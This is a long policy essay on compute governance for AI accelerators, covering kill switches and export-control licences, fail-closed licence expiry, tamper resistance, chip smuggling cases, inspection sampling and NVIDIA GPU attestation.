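The new rule weakens the industry's claim that tracking is infeasible. It also gives critics of tracking an example of what they fear, because an optional product became compulsory for some customers within a year. But NVIDIA has not changed its position on disabling GPUs. A neocloud that broke the rule might lose future supplies or face an investigation, but Fleet Intelligence would not shut down its GPUs.

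Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He now acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and said that no company could stop the trade alone.

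On the same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the first time for stronger restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

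On 4 December Congress had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether the clause about kill switches would remain. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Her summary of the bills did not mention disabling chips.

### Limits on the power to order a shutdown

Supporters of licensing accept that someone could misuse it, and they propose rules as well as engineering in response. Sastry, Heim and colleagues recommend that governments attach substantive and procedural safeguards to any control on computing power. For example, a law could state who may refuse a licence, on what grounds and with what evidence, and require the authority to publish each decision. Published limits would make quiet abuse harder, but they would do less to reassure foreign customers, because the country that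 passed the law could change it. The Chip Security Act's deadlines and its wording on further mechanisms changed within a year of its introduction.

Several regulators could also share control of the keys, as Petrie suggests, so that no single official, thief or hacked computer could act alone. This protects well against forged licences, but its effect on wrongful shutdowns is less clear, because a licensing authority stops a chip by refusing to sign its licence.

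Suppose nine regulators each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to license a smuggled chip. But any four regulators could stop a legitimate chip by withholding their signatures, because only five would be left. In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* regulators, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. If the requirement were lowered to four signatures, it would take six regulators to block a licence, but a thief would need only four keys.

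| Signatures needed, out of nine | Keys a thief must steal to license a chip | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |

Shared control cannot give maximum protection against both smuggling and wrongful shutdown. Which regulators hold keys matters as much as how many do. An importing country would feel safest if its own regulators held enough keys to renew its licences without foreign help, but the exporting country could then no longer enforce its terms there.

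The remaining safeguard is a right of appeal, with a quick way to restore a chip after a mistake. Restoration is easy in most licensing schemes, since the chip needs only a new licence. But if an enclosure physically damages the accelerator when it detects tampering, the chip can't be restored, and a successful appeal could bring only compensation.

Longer licences leave more time for an appeal. In the earlier example of a chip that stores three licences, a court or review panel would have about three weeks to act before the chip stopped, if the regulator gave notice at once. With daily renewal, as on Azure Sphere, most appeals would take place after the shutdown. But a smuggler, or a laboratory running a dangerous model, would have the same three weeks before the chip stopped.

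These safeguards reasonably address fears of casual or secret abuse by one official, but they are much less convincing to a country that distrusts every government holding a key.

### What evidence would change minds

The security objection is the easiest to test. A manufacturer could build a licence check into a real accelerator, let independent specialists attack both the chip and the licensing service, and publish the results. If the specialists repeatedly failed to cause an unauthorised shutdown, that would weaken NVIDIA's claim that a kill switch mainly helps hackers. A single cheap attack that worked on every chip of one model would strongly support the claim.

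Sales figures could test the prediction that customers will leave. If neoclouds outside the United States keep buying NVIDIA chips at a similar rate under the new rule, that would suggest buyers will at least accept tracking. They might still refuse a disable function, so supporters of licensing would need separate evidence, such as orders for chips that openly included one. The most persuasive evidence against the sovereignty objection, which no laboratory test could settle, would be a licensing authority continuing to renew the other side's licences, as it had promised, during a serious political dispute.

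Whether export control needs a disable function in addition to location checks depends on what happens after a check fails. If most failures lead to recovered chips, prosecutions or cancelled orders, a disable function would add little to export control, although it might still be useful for a treaty or an AI emergency. If the checks mainly identify a growing number of chips that investigators cannot reach, leaving enforcement to the law will become harder to defend. The Commerce Department's audits of the neoclouds could provide the first figures on this if the department publishes how many chips went missing and how many it recovered.

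## Whether a chip that hears nothing should stop

A disconnected chip receives neither a revocation notice nor a software update, so whether it stops depends on what its designers made it do when no message arrives.

A device that cannot complete a check can either stop (fail closed) or keep running (fail open). An Azure Sphere device continues its local work after its 24-hour certificate lapses, while an accelerator that needed an operating licence would stop once the licence expired. Failing open suits honest owners because a network outage doesn't stop their chips, but failing closed suits the regulator because an owner who disconnects a chip can run it only until its licence expires. Failing open has a long history on the web, and at least two consumer products have failed closed by accident.

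### Browsers that carried on

A web browser is a relying party. When it opens a secure website, it receives the site's certificate, which the issuer may have revoked. For years browsers could check this by querying the issuer's server with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, considers what a browser should do if it gets no answer. It calls rejecting the certificate "hard-fail" and accepting it "soft-fail", which correspond to fail-closed and fail-open.

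Browsers accepted the certificate when a revocation lookup got no answer, because lookups sometimes fail by chance. Hotel Wi-Fi login pages also often use a secure connection themselves but block access to the lookup service until the guest has logged in. And if every browser had required an answer, an attacker could have taken down many websites by disabling one lookup service.

This made the check useless against the attackers it was meant to stop, and an earlier ImperialViolet post (2012) compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To impersonate a website with a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the lookup too.

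ImperialViolet allows one exception. If someone emails a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key, the victim's computer can look up the certificate before running it. The lookup will normally succeed, because the sender probably doesn't control the victim's network. A fail-open check can therefore work when the adversary doesn't control the connection. The operator of an AI chip does control it, so a fail-open check on an accelerator would stop only operators who chose not to block the lookup.

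The web also had a fail-closed option, Must-Staple. A website's owner could ask for a certificate that browsers would accept only with a recent signed statement that it was still valid. In *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Helme recalls that few owners wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Owners of licensed chips would have the same objection, and their equipment is much more expensive.

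### From revocation to expiry

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, turned off its online revocation service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). Let's Encrypt closed it mainly for privacy, because each lookup revealed to the authority which website a person at a particular internet address was visiting. Google's certification authority postponed its own shutdown because some customers needed more time, and planned it for 1 May 2026 (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

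Browsers now rely mainly on lists downloaded in advance. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox stores a compressed record of all four million or so revoked web certificates and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Chrome's hand-picked list is twice as large and covers about 1% of revocations.

Mozilla reasonably says that revocation now works in Firefox, but a browser that stops receiving updates will not receive new revocations. Published revocation lists can also be wrong. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that a database problem left recent revocations off the authority's lists.

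In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted without opposition to cut the maximum life of certificates for public websites from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025). The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation is unreliable partly because several parties must act before it takes effect, whereas expiry dates and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable".

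Let's Encrypt went further in January 2026 by offering all its customers certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that these are optional because not every customer has automated renewal. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives February 2028 as the deadline for reducing that to 45.

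The web has thus moved towards the principle behind operating licences. This is good evidence that expiry works better than revocation when messages may not arrive. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a mistake would do, because a website's server keeps running after its certificate expires, while an accelerator would stop when its licence expired.

### Two accidental shutdowns

According to Microsoft's certificate documentation for Azure Sphere, expired certificates are a common cause of failures in internet-connected devices. Two well-known products have failed this way, although neither manufacturer meant to shut them down.

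Oculus, a virtual-reality company owned by Facebook, had signed part of the software for its Rift headset with a certificate that expired on 7 March 2018. The software runs on the owner's computer, which could no longer confirm that this part was genuine. All Rift headsets stopped working, according to Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018). Oculus could not send out a repair through its normal update route, because the expired certificate blocked that too.

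GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018) reports that Oculus released a patch about 20 hours after first acknowledging the problem. The company offered affected customers $15 in store credit.

Google's failure lasted longer. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, which play online video on a television, and the related Chromecast Audio stopped working with Google's apps because a certificate had expired after ten years without being replaced (Cluley, 2025, *Chromecast chaos*). A user who examined Google's fix found that its only significant change was a new certificate for the same key, valid until 2045 (CyberInsider, 2025, *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*).

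Delivering that certificate took much longer than making it. According to Google's support forum updates (Google, 2025), the company had found the cause by 11 March, began sending the repair on 13 March and declared the problem fixed on 17 March. A device had to be online to receive the repair. Some owners had already factory-reset their devices, and several said Google's troubleshooting advice had told them to. These owners also needed a new version of a phone app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March.

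The Chromecasts themselves kept running and still worked with unofficial apps such as VLC, but Google's apps rejected them, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*. This was shutdown by isolation, as on Azure Sphere. The Rift is closer to a licensed chip, because the check that failed ran on the owner's own machine.

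Long licences carry their own risk, so these cases do not show that short ones are more dangerous. The owner of a ten-year certificate renews it only once a decade, and the people who know how may have left by then. A daily licence would need about 3,650 renewals over the same period, so a fault in the process would show up almost immediately, but chips would start to stop just as quickly.

Oculus's blocked update route is a more useful warning, because a company cannot fix an expired credential through a channel that depends on it. Petrie's licensing designs avoid this problem, since a chip whose licence has run out can still accept a new one, which the owner can supply as a file.

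### How long should a licence last?

If every licence lasts for a time *T*, chips renew only at expiry, and expiry dates are spread evenly, then a chip takes an average of *T*/2 to stop after a shutdown order, and *T* at most, as with Azure Sphere's certificates.

The same licence length, *T*, determines how much harm an outage does. If the licensing service fails for a time *D* shorter than *T*, a fraction *D*/*T* of the chips will need a new licence during the outage and will stop until the service recovers. If *D* is longer than *T*, every chip with a working licence check will stop. A smuggled chip with its licence check disabled would keep running.

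The table applies outage lengths from three real incidents to a licensing service. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some certificates in its own chain broke industry policy (Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026)). The halt lasted about 2.4 hours, from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). The Rift repair took about 20 hours and the main Chromecast repair took eight days.

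| Licence length | Average delay in a shutdown | Longest delay | Chips stopped by a 2.4-hour outage | Chips stopped by a 20-hour outage | Chips stopped by an 8-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 10% | 83% | All |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1.4% | 12% | All |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0.3% | 2.8% | 27% |

Daily licences are less fragile than they look in the table, because a sensible operator would renew them before the last moment. Most software that renews Let's Encrypt certificates does so 60 days into their 90-day life. mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026) notes that an outage of a few hours therefore rarely makes a certificate expire.

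If chips renew their licences when a time *s* remains, an outage shorter than *s* stops none of them, but shutdown takes longer on average. Each chip then always has between *s* and *T* left, so the average delay rises from *T*/2 to (*T* + *s*)/2, although the longest delay is still *T*. With a one-week licence renewed when a third of it remains, the service could fail for 56 hours without stopping any chips, and an average shutdown would take about 4.7 days instead of 3.5. A daily licence renewed when a third of it remains could survive an outage of eight hours, but not one of 20.

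However often a chip renews its licence, the licence has to last longer than the longest outage the chip must survive, and no longer than the regulator can wait for a shutdown. If that outage is longer than the regulator can wait, no licence length meets both requirements.

In 2024, Petrie suggested giving each chip enough licences to spare its owner paperwork but few enough that a regulator could still halt it in an emergency. His 2025 design recommends that licences last for days, for example, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. He also advises planning for emergencies by arranging to send the chips' requests and the new licences by satellite link or on storage devices carried by hand.

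These emergency channels deal with a broken connection between the chips and the service. They would not help if the service stopped signing licences, because a courier would have none to deliver. Let's Encrypt had a failure of this kind on 8 May 2026, when its network was working but it had stopped issuing certificates.

The 2025 design is also vulnerable to power cuts. Because a chip's allowance returns to zero every time it starts, a brief power cut during an outage of the licensing service would stop every chip in the building. The firmware design is less vulnerable, because a restarted chip can begin another stored licence.

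If licensing services in several jurisdictions could each renew a chip's licence, an outage at one service would not stop the chip, but one sympathetic government could keep a smuggled chip running. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed in detail a way for jurisdictions to share the power to disable chips.

### Clocks that the owner can change

A licence with an end date works only if the chip has the correct date. After the Rift failed, some owners got it running again by setting back their computers' clocks. Some Chromecast owners set back the date on their phones to get through setup. A smuggler would have the same control over a machine's clock.

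Secure hardware doesn't automatically give a chip a trustworthy clock. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, which runs sensitive programs in a protected area so that the machine's other software cannot read or alter them. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) point out in *Triad* that this protection does not cover the time reported by the operating system, although some services need the time to decide whether a permission is valid. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), these environments rely on time sources outside the protected area, such as a counter in the processor or a time server on the network. Software with enough privileges can change the counter's reading.

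Some processors based on Arm's designs give the protected area its own counter and timer. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, notes that these have no secure way to synchronise with the correct time. Other systems protect time messages from alteration in transit over the network, but untrusted software on the machine can still delay them. A clock set by a delayed message will be behind, and a chip relying on it would treat an expired licence as current.

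These papers are about general-purpose processors. An accelerator with its own sealed clock might do better, but the clock would have to keep running while the machine was off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components for hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Petrie's designs avoid the problem because they count clock cycles or operations instead of days. Changing the date therefore gains the owner nothing.

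The disadvantage is that nobody can say exactly when a chip will stop. If an embedded block's allowance lasts a week at full speed, it will last two weeks at half speed, and a chip that is switched on but idle could keep its allowance indefinitely. The delays in the table are therefore correct only for chips that work at full speed. The regulator does know the most work a chip can do before it stops.

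For a large training run, a limit on computation is probably more useful than an expiry date, because the danger depends on how much computation the developer completes. The limit is less useful against a harmful AI model that is already running, which might need only a little computation to do damage.

### The delay that each purpose can tolerate

People who disagree about fail-closed chips often have different emergencies in mind. For export control, a month's delay looks tolerable, because a smuggled chip that ran for 30 days after its last renewal would still lose more than 98% of a five-year working life. If honest owners renewed their 30-day licences with ten days left, an outage as long as Google's eight-day repair would not stop their chips. On these figures, unreliable licensing services are not a strong argument against fail-closed chips for export control, although the objections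 about misuse and foreign dependence remain.

A dangerous training run allows less delay. After the regulator decided to stop it, a run that normally takes 90 days could complete up to a third of its work on a 30-day licence, about 8% on a one-week licence and about 1% on a daily one. A regulator who needed daily licences would have to run a service that always recovered from outages within a day. If the danger might grow within hours, even a daily licence would be too slow, and someone would have to cut the power.

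Governments could settle part of the disagreement by agreeing on the longest acceptable delay for each purpose. They would then need to know how long outages of licensing services last. Petrie's suggestion of days is a sensible starting point, but he doesn't base it on outage records.

Outage records can overstate how long a certificate authority stopped issuing certificates. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*, an independent log, reports two outages since 8 May 2026, with almost 156 hours of downtime in total. About 34 of those hours come from a June incident that the log describes as degraded performance. The other 122 or so come from the May incident, in which Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for only 2.4 hours. The log apparently counts the time until Let's Encrypt closed its incident report. A regulator who believed the 122-hour figure would reject a one-week licence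 that left 56 hours to spare, while one who used the 2.4-hour figure might accept a daily licence.

Rare failures are hard to estimate even from an accurate record. If a service went ten years without an outage longer than a day, and such outages happened independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about three per decade, at the usual 95% confidence level. With daily licences, each of those outages would stop every compliant chip. A trial could measure ordinary faults within a year or two, but the regulator would still have to choose a licence length without knowing how long the worst outage might last.

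## Whether the lock holds when the operator is the adversary

The length of a licence matters only while the check on the chip works. An operator who can disable the check can run the chip for the rest of its working life, whether the last licence was for a day or a month.

Operators of Azure Sphere devices usually want the certificate check to work. For example, a water company that owns a pump controller also runs the server that checks the controller's certificate, so it wants the check to catch intruders. An export-control or treaty shutdown, however, acts against the operator, who controls the building, the power supply and the network cable.

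### What the operator can refuse

Shutdown by isolation is the easiest to escape. It works only if the device needs services that check its certificate. A smuggler's accelerators communicate mainly with one another and with the smuggler's own servers, and the smuggler has no reason to make any of them check certificates. Isolation could still hurt an operator who needs the trust of outsiders. For example, some of a cloud company's customers might demand attestation before uploading confidential data, and the company would lose them if its chips could no longer attest.

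Shutting down a device through an update requires the operator's cooperation. An application on an Azure Sphere device can delay an operating-system update for only a day, but an operator can delay it indefinitely by unplugging the network cable. Rollback fuses do not prevent this, because a device blows them only when it installs an update.

Once the licence check is in place, the chip's permission runs out even if the operator ignores the regulator. The operator's remaining option is to attack the check. The chip's designers have to settle its physical protection before it leaves the factory, but an attacker can wait years for better tools or for someone else to discover a flaw. A chip that has spent those years in a warehouse won't have received a fix for that flaw.

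CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes two kinds of location check. In the usual kind, a trusted server times the chip's replies, and the chip only has to sign them. The chip could instead do the timing and slow itself down whenever it failed to prove that it was outside a restricted region. A chip that enforces the rule itself would need much stronger hardware security, because its owner could gain by tampering with the part that decides.

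### Who might attack the chip

CNAS describes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which differ in how much the owner would spend on an attack and how much the owner fears discovery. The stages of its plan match these settings fairly well. A firmware licence could discourage an owner who would make little effort to defeat it, and tamper-evident hardware could deter one who would cheat secretly. An openly hostile owner doesn't care about being discovered, so the hardware itself has to withstand the attack. CNAS cites exports of controlled chips to China as an example of a more adversarial environment, where the mechanisms would need substantial testing before anyone relied on them.

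Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources instead.

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What protection can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly on firmware and software | Make cheating cost more than complying, largely with existing techniques |
| Well-resourced groups outside government, in countries that tolerate them | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying, with stronger physical protection |
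| States with specialist laboratories | Alteration of individual chips, or a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture | Ensure that an attack leaves evidence for someone to find |

Ansari is fairly optimistic about companies, because secure boot and signed firmware already exist in some form on chips such as the H100. He expects that the second group could buy the equipment for some physical attacks commercially. He thinks a state could defeat the protection on a single chip but considers repeating the work on thousands economically implausible. He is more worried that a state might plant a flaw at the factory, which would affect an entire production run. Tamper-evidence would be little use against that, since nobody would have opened the finished chips.

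Neither classification is enough by itself. A state that secretly violates a treaty it has signed may have the same laboratories as a state that openly runs smuggled chips, but only the first has reason to fear an inspector's report. Ansari's advice to settle for evidence of tampering therefore suits the first state much better than the second.

### What present hardware can withstand

NVIDIA does not claim that its current protections would stop a determined owner. CNAS points out that the company's security paper for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as "out-of-scope threat vectors". Excluding those attacks is sensible for a cloud product, but it leaves a serious gap in a lock meant to resist the data centre's owner.

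Some blockchain developers already face a version of this problem because they run sensitive programs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas inside processors. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) lists the lack of security against physical attacks among the serious limitations of current TEEs. In 2025, researchers reported defeating attestation on commercial processors through physical access.

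A regulator can't rely on attestation that the operator can falsify. A forged report could describe approved software and a modest workload while the machine did something else. Forgery of this kind wouldn't defeat Petrie's basic firmware licence, because it doesn't require any attestation from the chip. But if a regulator renewed licences only after receiving a satisfactory report on the chip's location or past use, it could renew them for smugglers who forged the report.

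Even designs that treat the operator as the main threat may assume that the chip itself is safe. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove what software is running on a chip that combines an ordinary processor with reconfigurable circuits. It allows for physical attacks by the machine's owner, but assumes that the owner cannot access the chip's internal state or intercept signals between its parts. That assumption is reasonable for their work, but whether it holds is the main question for an export-control lock.

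*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reports that nobody knows how secure these protected areas are on AI chips in practice, because independent testing has been lacking. Earlier tests of the equivalent feature on ordinary processors found numerous potential vulnerabilities. The paper also says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

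A sealed enclosure around the accelerator would add protection, but it would have to allow for cooling and, as Reuel and colleagues note, for fast connections between chips to pass through its wall. Repairs are another obstacle. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier research design that put GPUs and other accelerators inside a tamper-resistant server case with intrusion detection. Staff could open the case for maintenance without setting off the protection, and they warn that a dishonest cloud provider could exploit this. An enclosure meant to restrain the operator would need someone else to authorise repairs.

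AI companies have their own reasons to pay for more secure hardware. CNAS argues that much of the same research would help protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft by staff or other intruders with access to the machines. It cites a RAND study in which 32 experts were interviewed and strongly agreed that such protection needs to improve. This demand could bring money and testing to the development of secure hardware. But a product that protects a laboratory from its own employees may still let management turn the protection off, which would be unacceptable in a lock meant to restrain the owner.

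### When a device key leaks

If someone copies an accelerator's private key, the licensing authority can blacklist the key and reject any later report signed with it. Shen and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the service that registers the devices' keys publishes a revocation list. Blacklisting the key also shuts out the genuine chip, which is fair if the owner helped copy the key but hard on an owner who was the victim.

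The authority first has to discover the theft. A report signed with the copied key looks the same as a genuine one. Two reports arriving at once from distant places might expose the copy, but only if both the copy and the original were in use.

An honest owner would then want a new key for the chip, and whether that is possible depends on where the chip stores its secrets. Shen and colleagues explain that if the root of trust is in fuses and the designers left no spare capacity, revoking and replacing its key is infeasible. If the chip keeps the secret in battery-powered memory, the registration service can erase it and write a new one, possibly remotely, but a flat battery also erases the key.

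Some attestation keys are easier to replace because the chip derives them from its root secret and its current startup software. If a flaw in that software exposes the derived key, updating the software produces a new key, which is secure only while the root secret is safe.

Azure Sphere burns its device keys into fuses, so Microsoft would presumably have to block a compromised device permanently. A dishwasher manufacturer would lose one inexpensive microcontroller, but an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and its owner would want to know who would pay to replace it.

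The worst case is a flaw that exposes the fused root keys of every chip of one model. Microsoft can stop trusting a faulty software release because connected devices can install a better one and attest again. An update might not restore trust in chips whose root keys have been exposed. The authority would then have to blacklist every chip of that model, including those of honest owners, or keep accepting reports it could no longer trust.

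### What smugglers and thieves have done

In its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China through diversion in 2024, but it gives no source for the figure. Ansari, however, quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote in 2025 that most assessments considered diversion "relatively small and insignificant".

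Diverted chips could matter even if they are a small share of world production. Petrie designed his embedded off-switches to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The Action Fund's estimate of the number diverted in 2024 is 14 times that threshold, so the true total could be far below the estimate and still exceed 10,000.

Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to buy 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a data centre there for inspectors to see, and later sent them to China. At the average prices implied by the Action Fund's estimate, about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, the shipment was worth roughly $86 million to $120 million.

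In March 2026 US prosecutors charged people tied to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around AI chips, for allegedly diverting such servers to China. If the allegations are true, a licensing scheme can't trust everyone in the supply chain. A server maker handles chips before the customer does, and a regulator might depend on its records to know where each chip went.

These cases are good evidence that people will spend a lot of money and effort to evade export controls. They provide little evidence about whether the same people could defeat a lock, because the chips had none. The smuggler in Malaysia needed paperwork, a building and a freight company. To defeat a lock, he would also have needed hardware specialists, or a customer who employed some.

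In at least one well-known case, a remote lock was used against a thief in enemy territory. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Russian-occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They transported some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where they found that the harvesters had been locked remotely and would not start.

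The case shows that a remote lock can still work after a hostile party has taken the machine, but it is weaker evidence about accelerators. A harvester works in open fields, where it can receive a signal, whereas an accelerator can be kept in a shielded building. The thieves also appear to have taken the machines without planning for the lock. CNN's source said that they had since found advisers who were trying to bypass it, and that the machines would be worth something as spare parts anyway. The 2,400 smuggled chips were worth around 20 times as much as all the stolen machinery, so smugglers could afford to spend much more on bypassing a lock.

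### Evidence of tampering instead of prevention

The main reply is that the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves traces that an inspector will come to look for. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country that attacked its own chips might succeed, but it would risk later discovery through an inspection, a laboratory examination of a chip's interior or a mismatch in a register of chips.

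Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of a large cluster shows signs of tampering, and an inspector examines *m* chips chosen at random, the chance of missing all the altered ones is about

(1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

In a cluster of 10,000 chips with 1,000 altered, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip about 96% of the time. If only 100 were altered, an inspector would need to examine about 300 chips for nearly the same confidence. A cheat who wants a large amount of computing power has to alter many chips, which makes discovery more likely.

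The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the signs are subtle and the inspector misses half of the altered chips, the sample in the first case has to grow from 30 to about 60. Some examinations might also destroy the chip. Destroying 30 chips at $36,000 to $50,000 each would cost $1.1 million to $1.5 million, which is tolerable for a cluster worth several hundred million dollars but would need an agreement about who pays.

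Physical inspection is also one of the few parts of the scheme that Ansari rates as deployable now. He would combine it with a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction, so that a missing chip would be a warning. He also cites a more demanding framework for auditing AI companies, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

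The Malaysian case shows a weakness in relying on visits. According to the account, the 2,400 chips appear to have been genuine and in the right place when the inspectors came, so they would have learned nothing from a tamper-evident seal. The smuggler broke the rules afterwards by moving the chips. Repeat visits or location checks might have revealed the move, but Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

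Inspectors can also examine only sites they know about. Unlike nuclear material, which gives off radiation that equipment can detect at a border, a crate of accelerators gives off nothing distinctive. A treaty would therefore need another way to find undeclared data centres, such as monitoring power use or searching from the air for waste heat.

### Where inspectors cannot go

The IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects, and Ansari expects any similar body for AI to have the same limit. A government secretly using smuggled chips would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine them. Evidence of tampering is no deterrent if inspectors never see it, so in this setting the lock has to resist tampering without the help of inspections.

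The lock could still be useful without being perfect. CNAS argues that an enclosure can be a strong deterrent if tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. How expensive it must be depends on the owner's alternatives. A company that could get a licence by filing reports will comply if an attack costs more than filing them. A buyer under an embargo cannot get a licence, so an attack makes sense whenever it costs less than a working chip is worth.

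If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields a working chip worth *V*, the attack pays when

*pV* > *c*.

Suppose a working chip is worth $40,000, a locked one is worth nothing, and half of all attempts to unlock one ruin the chip. The owner could justify spending up to $20,000 on each attempt. Protection that adds a few hundred dollars of work per chip would not deter this owner, and the cost of developing the attack may not either. If a state spent $50 million developing a method and used it on 10,000 chips, the development cost would be only $5,000 per chip.

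Ansari's view that attacks on thousands of chips are economically implausible therefore depends on the cost of repeating an attack, but he gives no figure for that cost. Practice might lower it. A state might also pay far more than the market price if it could not get the chips any other way.

Even a lock that a state can afford to break would reduce how much computing power the state could buy. If breaking the lock raised the total cost of a smuggled chip from $40,000 to $60,000, the same budget would buy a third fewer chips. That reduction may be useful for export control, which aims to slow a rival down. It is a poor safeguard against a single catastrophic training run, which might need no more chips than the state could still buy.

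### Tests that would settle the question

*flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for accelerators with guarantee processors, aimed to demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet tested this design or Petrie's embedded off-switch against physical attacks, though he allows that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

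The most useful evidence would come from public red-team tests, in which independent specialists try to defeat the hardware. These tests would have to use chips built for governance, with the licence check and physical protection in place, because a successful attack on today's H100 would mainly confirm a weakness that NVIDIA already acknowledges. CNAS suggests that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could explore red-team tests and rewards for finding flaws. The US standard FIPS 140-3 defines four levels of security for processors that handle secrets, and could be a starting point for deciding what a chip should withstand.

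Testers could publish their results without revealing their methods. The most important results would be the cost of unlocking the hundredth chip, the number of chips ruined in the process, and whether a method that worked on one chip also worked on others of the same model. The cost of unlocking the first chip matters less, because a smuggler with thousands of chips could spread it across all of them.

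Tamper-evidence needs a different test. Organisers could give inspectors a mix of untouched chips and chips that specialists had altered, without saying which were which, and count how many altered ones the inspectors found. The measured detection rate would replace the guess in the sampling calculation.

If testers could unlock chips repeatedly for a few hundred dollars each, licences would be worth having only where owners accept inspections. If each success still cost tens of thousands of dollars after a hundred attempts, the case for putting locks on chips that might be smuggled would be much stronger. A high rate of detecting tampering would support a treaty even if the locks were easy to break, but it would not help with chips where inspectors cannot go.

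## Whether one service can govern a data centre's accelerators

Most accelerators work in large data centres whose operators would probably obey a licensing rule. These operators have little reason to attack the lock, but they would have to trust the licensing service not to stop their machines by mistake. They may run tens of thousands of chips on one job, so a single wrong refusal could disrupt far more than one chip's work. Azure Sphere avoids this problem because its devices, such as dishwashers, mostly work alone, and one losing its certificate does not affect the others.

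### How a data-centre GPU proves itself

NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each Hopper and Blackwell GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a root of trust on the chip verifies this key and allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run.

The company designed GPU attestation mainly for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the cloud company that owns the machine. Before uploading anything sensitive, the customer's software can run a check:

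1. The GPU answers a nonce with a signed report of its firmware and settings, and with a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.
2. A verifier checks the answer. The customer can run the verifier locally or use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service in the cloud.
3. The verifier compares the report with reference measurements, which are the fingerprints NVIDIA publishes for approved versions of the driver and firmware.
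4. The verifier asks another NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that this service uses OCSP, the lookup protocol that browsers have largely given up.
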